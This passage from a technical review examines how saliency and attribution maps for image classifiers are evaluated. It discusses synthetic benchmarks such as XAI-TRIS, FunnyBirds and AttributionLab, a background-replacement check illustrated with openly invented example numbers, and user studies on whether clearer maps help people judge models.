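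*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tests 16 methods on the synthetic images of block shapes that Gjølbye and colleagues later used to test PatternLocal. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. The study's clearest score is the fraction of total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the shape. It doesn't penalise a map that marks only part of the shape, since a network may need only part of it.

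When shapes moved and rotated over smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network. On these images, a fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and a convolutional network was 100% accurate, but the convolutional network's maps placed noticeably more of their attribution on the shapes. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the shapes stayed in fixed positions but worse when the shapes moved.

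Clark and colleagues found that most methods marked more of the background when the noise was smoothed. They count these marks as false because the background is unrelated to the label. But smoothing also creates suppressors, so some of the marks may be faithful. The versions with independent noise are a fairer test of whether a method marks unused background, because in them the pixels outside the shape contain nothing that could help the classifier.

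The same objection applies to an earlier benchmark with linear classifiers. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the features that influence a model from those associated with the target, and grades methods against the latter. Most of the methods couldn't separate suppressors from informative features. If they had been graded against the features that influence the model, which for a linear model are those with non-zero weights, marks on suppressors would have counted as correct.

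Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of scenes for every class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. Their conclusion that any attribution to the background "is definitely an error" is too strong, because the random-patch experiment showed that networks can stay sensitive to uninformative content, and because a filter that detects the edge of a triangle has to compare pixels on both sides of that edge.

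They then checked which scores agreed with the true positions of the shapes. Average Drop agreed least, and their own score, ARCC, agreed most. ARCC combines ROAD with measures of how small a map is and how little it changes when the method is applied to the masked image. The preference for small maps probably helped, because many of the shapes were small. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark that doesn't use outlines as the answer, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

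### Invented birds and a network built by hand

*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because the birds are synthetic, an experimenter can produce the same bird without its beak and measure the change in the output, without having to fill a gap in the image. A faithful map should give more attribution to parts whose removal changes the output more. The paper reports that networks learn to ignore distracting content in these images. The overall *FunnyBirds* score mostly measures how a map treats the bird's parts, so a high score is weaker evidence about how the map treats the background.

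*AttributionLab* explains why training a network on controlled data isn't enough to show which features it uses. One of its networks learned from images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A map that left out the centre would therefore have been right, even though the benchmark's design made it look wrong.

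The paper therefore sets a network's weights by hand. The task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels among several patches. For each target colour, the network computes

ReLU(r + g + b − 2),

where r is 1 if the pixel's red value matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise, and g and b do the same for green and blue. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers count the matches, and this count is the class score. The background colour matches no target, so the correct attribution there is exactly zero. Pixels of rival colours count against the target once softmax has turned the scores into probabilities.

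DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, correctly highlighted the patches. But it gave some nearby pixels of similar colour positive scores and others negative scores, even though every pixel of the same colour contributes equally. *AttributionLab* treats such a failure as conclusive evidence that the method is unreliable in general, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

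A second version of the network reacts unpredictably to any colour outside the design, much as trained networks do with unfamiliar images. Painting an ignored background pixel in such a colour changes the output, so the pixel seems to matter. The paper concludes that the usual removal tests are unreliable. Any test that changes an image should therefore use replacements of a kind the network has already processed.

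### Replacing only the blank area

A reader with access to the classifier can test a blank area without retraining anything or knowing the right answer in advance. The procedure adapts the background swaps that researchers use to test classifiers, but lets the map decide which pixels to swap:

1. Select the blank area, for example the half of the image with scores closest to zero. Use the same fraction for every method, because larger areas are more likely to matter.
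2. Collect backgrounds from many other photographs. Include some of the same kind of scene, and leave out any that show the target class.
3. Copy each background into the blank area and keep every other pixel as it was.
4. Record the class score each time and subtract the original score.

The numbers below are invented. They show the changes for two classifiers that both give a photograph of a boat on a lake a "boat" score of 8.0. Both maps mark the boat and leave the water blank.

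| New content of the blank area | Classifier that ignores the water | Classifier that uses the water |
|---|---|---|
| Another lake | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Street | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Forest | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Desert | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Kitchen | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Average change | 0.0 | −1.72 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring signs | 0.12 | 1.72 |

The map is right for the first classifier and wrong for the second. The row for another lake is a control. It shows that pasting alone does little harm, so the drop of about 2 points elsewhere must come from losing the water or from what replaced it.

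The average change estimates how much the original background contributed compared with an ordinary background, while the average size of the changes shows how sensitive the classifier is to that area. If the five changes had been +2.1, −1.9, +1.8, −2.0 and 0.0, the average change would be zero, but the average size would be 1.56. The classifier would respond strongly to what appears in that area, even though the original water neither helped nor hurt overall. BlockMNIST networks may respond this way to the position of the square pattern.

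Using the class score instead of the probability matters when the image contains more evidence than is needed to classify it. In the example of two dogs, hiding one lowered the probability only from 0.99 to 0.97, but it cut the odds in favour of "dog" from 99:1 to about 32:1. Subtracting the average of all the class scores, as in the catamaran example, also removes shifts that the classes share.

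Deciding whether a change in score is small enough to count the blank area as ignored takes judgement. It helps to compare that change with the one from replacing an equally large area that the map marks. If replacing the marked area lowers the score by 6 points and replacing the blank area changes it by 0.12, the blank area can be treated as ignored for most purposes. If the two changes are similar, the map has failed to separate what the classifier uses from what it ignores, even if it looks clear.

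The check can still mislead. A street might add evidence for "car" or partly hide the boat's outline, so one large change in the score proves little, and it is better to try many replacements. Two parts of the blank area may also have opposite effects that cancel out, and replacing each half separately can reveal this. A new background also rarely matches the lighting on the object. If the classifier used the old background to correct for lighting, the score will change even though the background was not evidence for the class. The check is right to flag such a suppressor, but the change in score doesn't show whether the background served as evidence or as a correction.

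### Whether clearer maps help people

There is little evidence that clearer maps help people judge a model. Clark and colleagues cite a survey of explainable AI papers, which found that one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as hand-picked examples, and only one in five included a user study. The existing user studies often measure which maps people prefer, like the one in which physicians compared maps of CT scans.

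In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience saw gradient maps from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one that added smoothing to the adversarial training. Without knowing which network produced each map, they rated whether the map was sufficient to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification.

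Ratings like these can't show whether the trust was deserved. The noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained network can have clean gradient maps and still rely on the background. Someone who trusts such a network more because its map looks clean could wrongly conclude that it ignores the background.

A task with a right answer is more informative. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at maps for photographs that each contained at least two objects. Each map explained the model's response to a text prompt that the participants couldn't see, and they had to work out which object the prompt named. This tests whether people can read the map, but a map that leaves out the background would make the task easier even if the model relied on the background.

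Whether a map is helpful also depends on what a person wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that people may misread a map that addresses a different question from theirs. For example, it may explain why the network chose this model of car when they wanted to know why it classified the image as a car at all. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier in new surroundings mainly needs to know whether it will still work there.

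A study could directly test whether clearer maps help people judge which network will fail. It could use the two ResNet50s that Xiao and colleagues trained, one on original photographs and the other on images with random backgrounds. Only the first loses much accuracy when the background doesn't match the class. Participants would say which network will fail, and the study would compare their answers when they see DMBP maps from both networks, plain gradient maps from both, or no maps.
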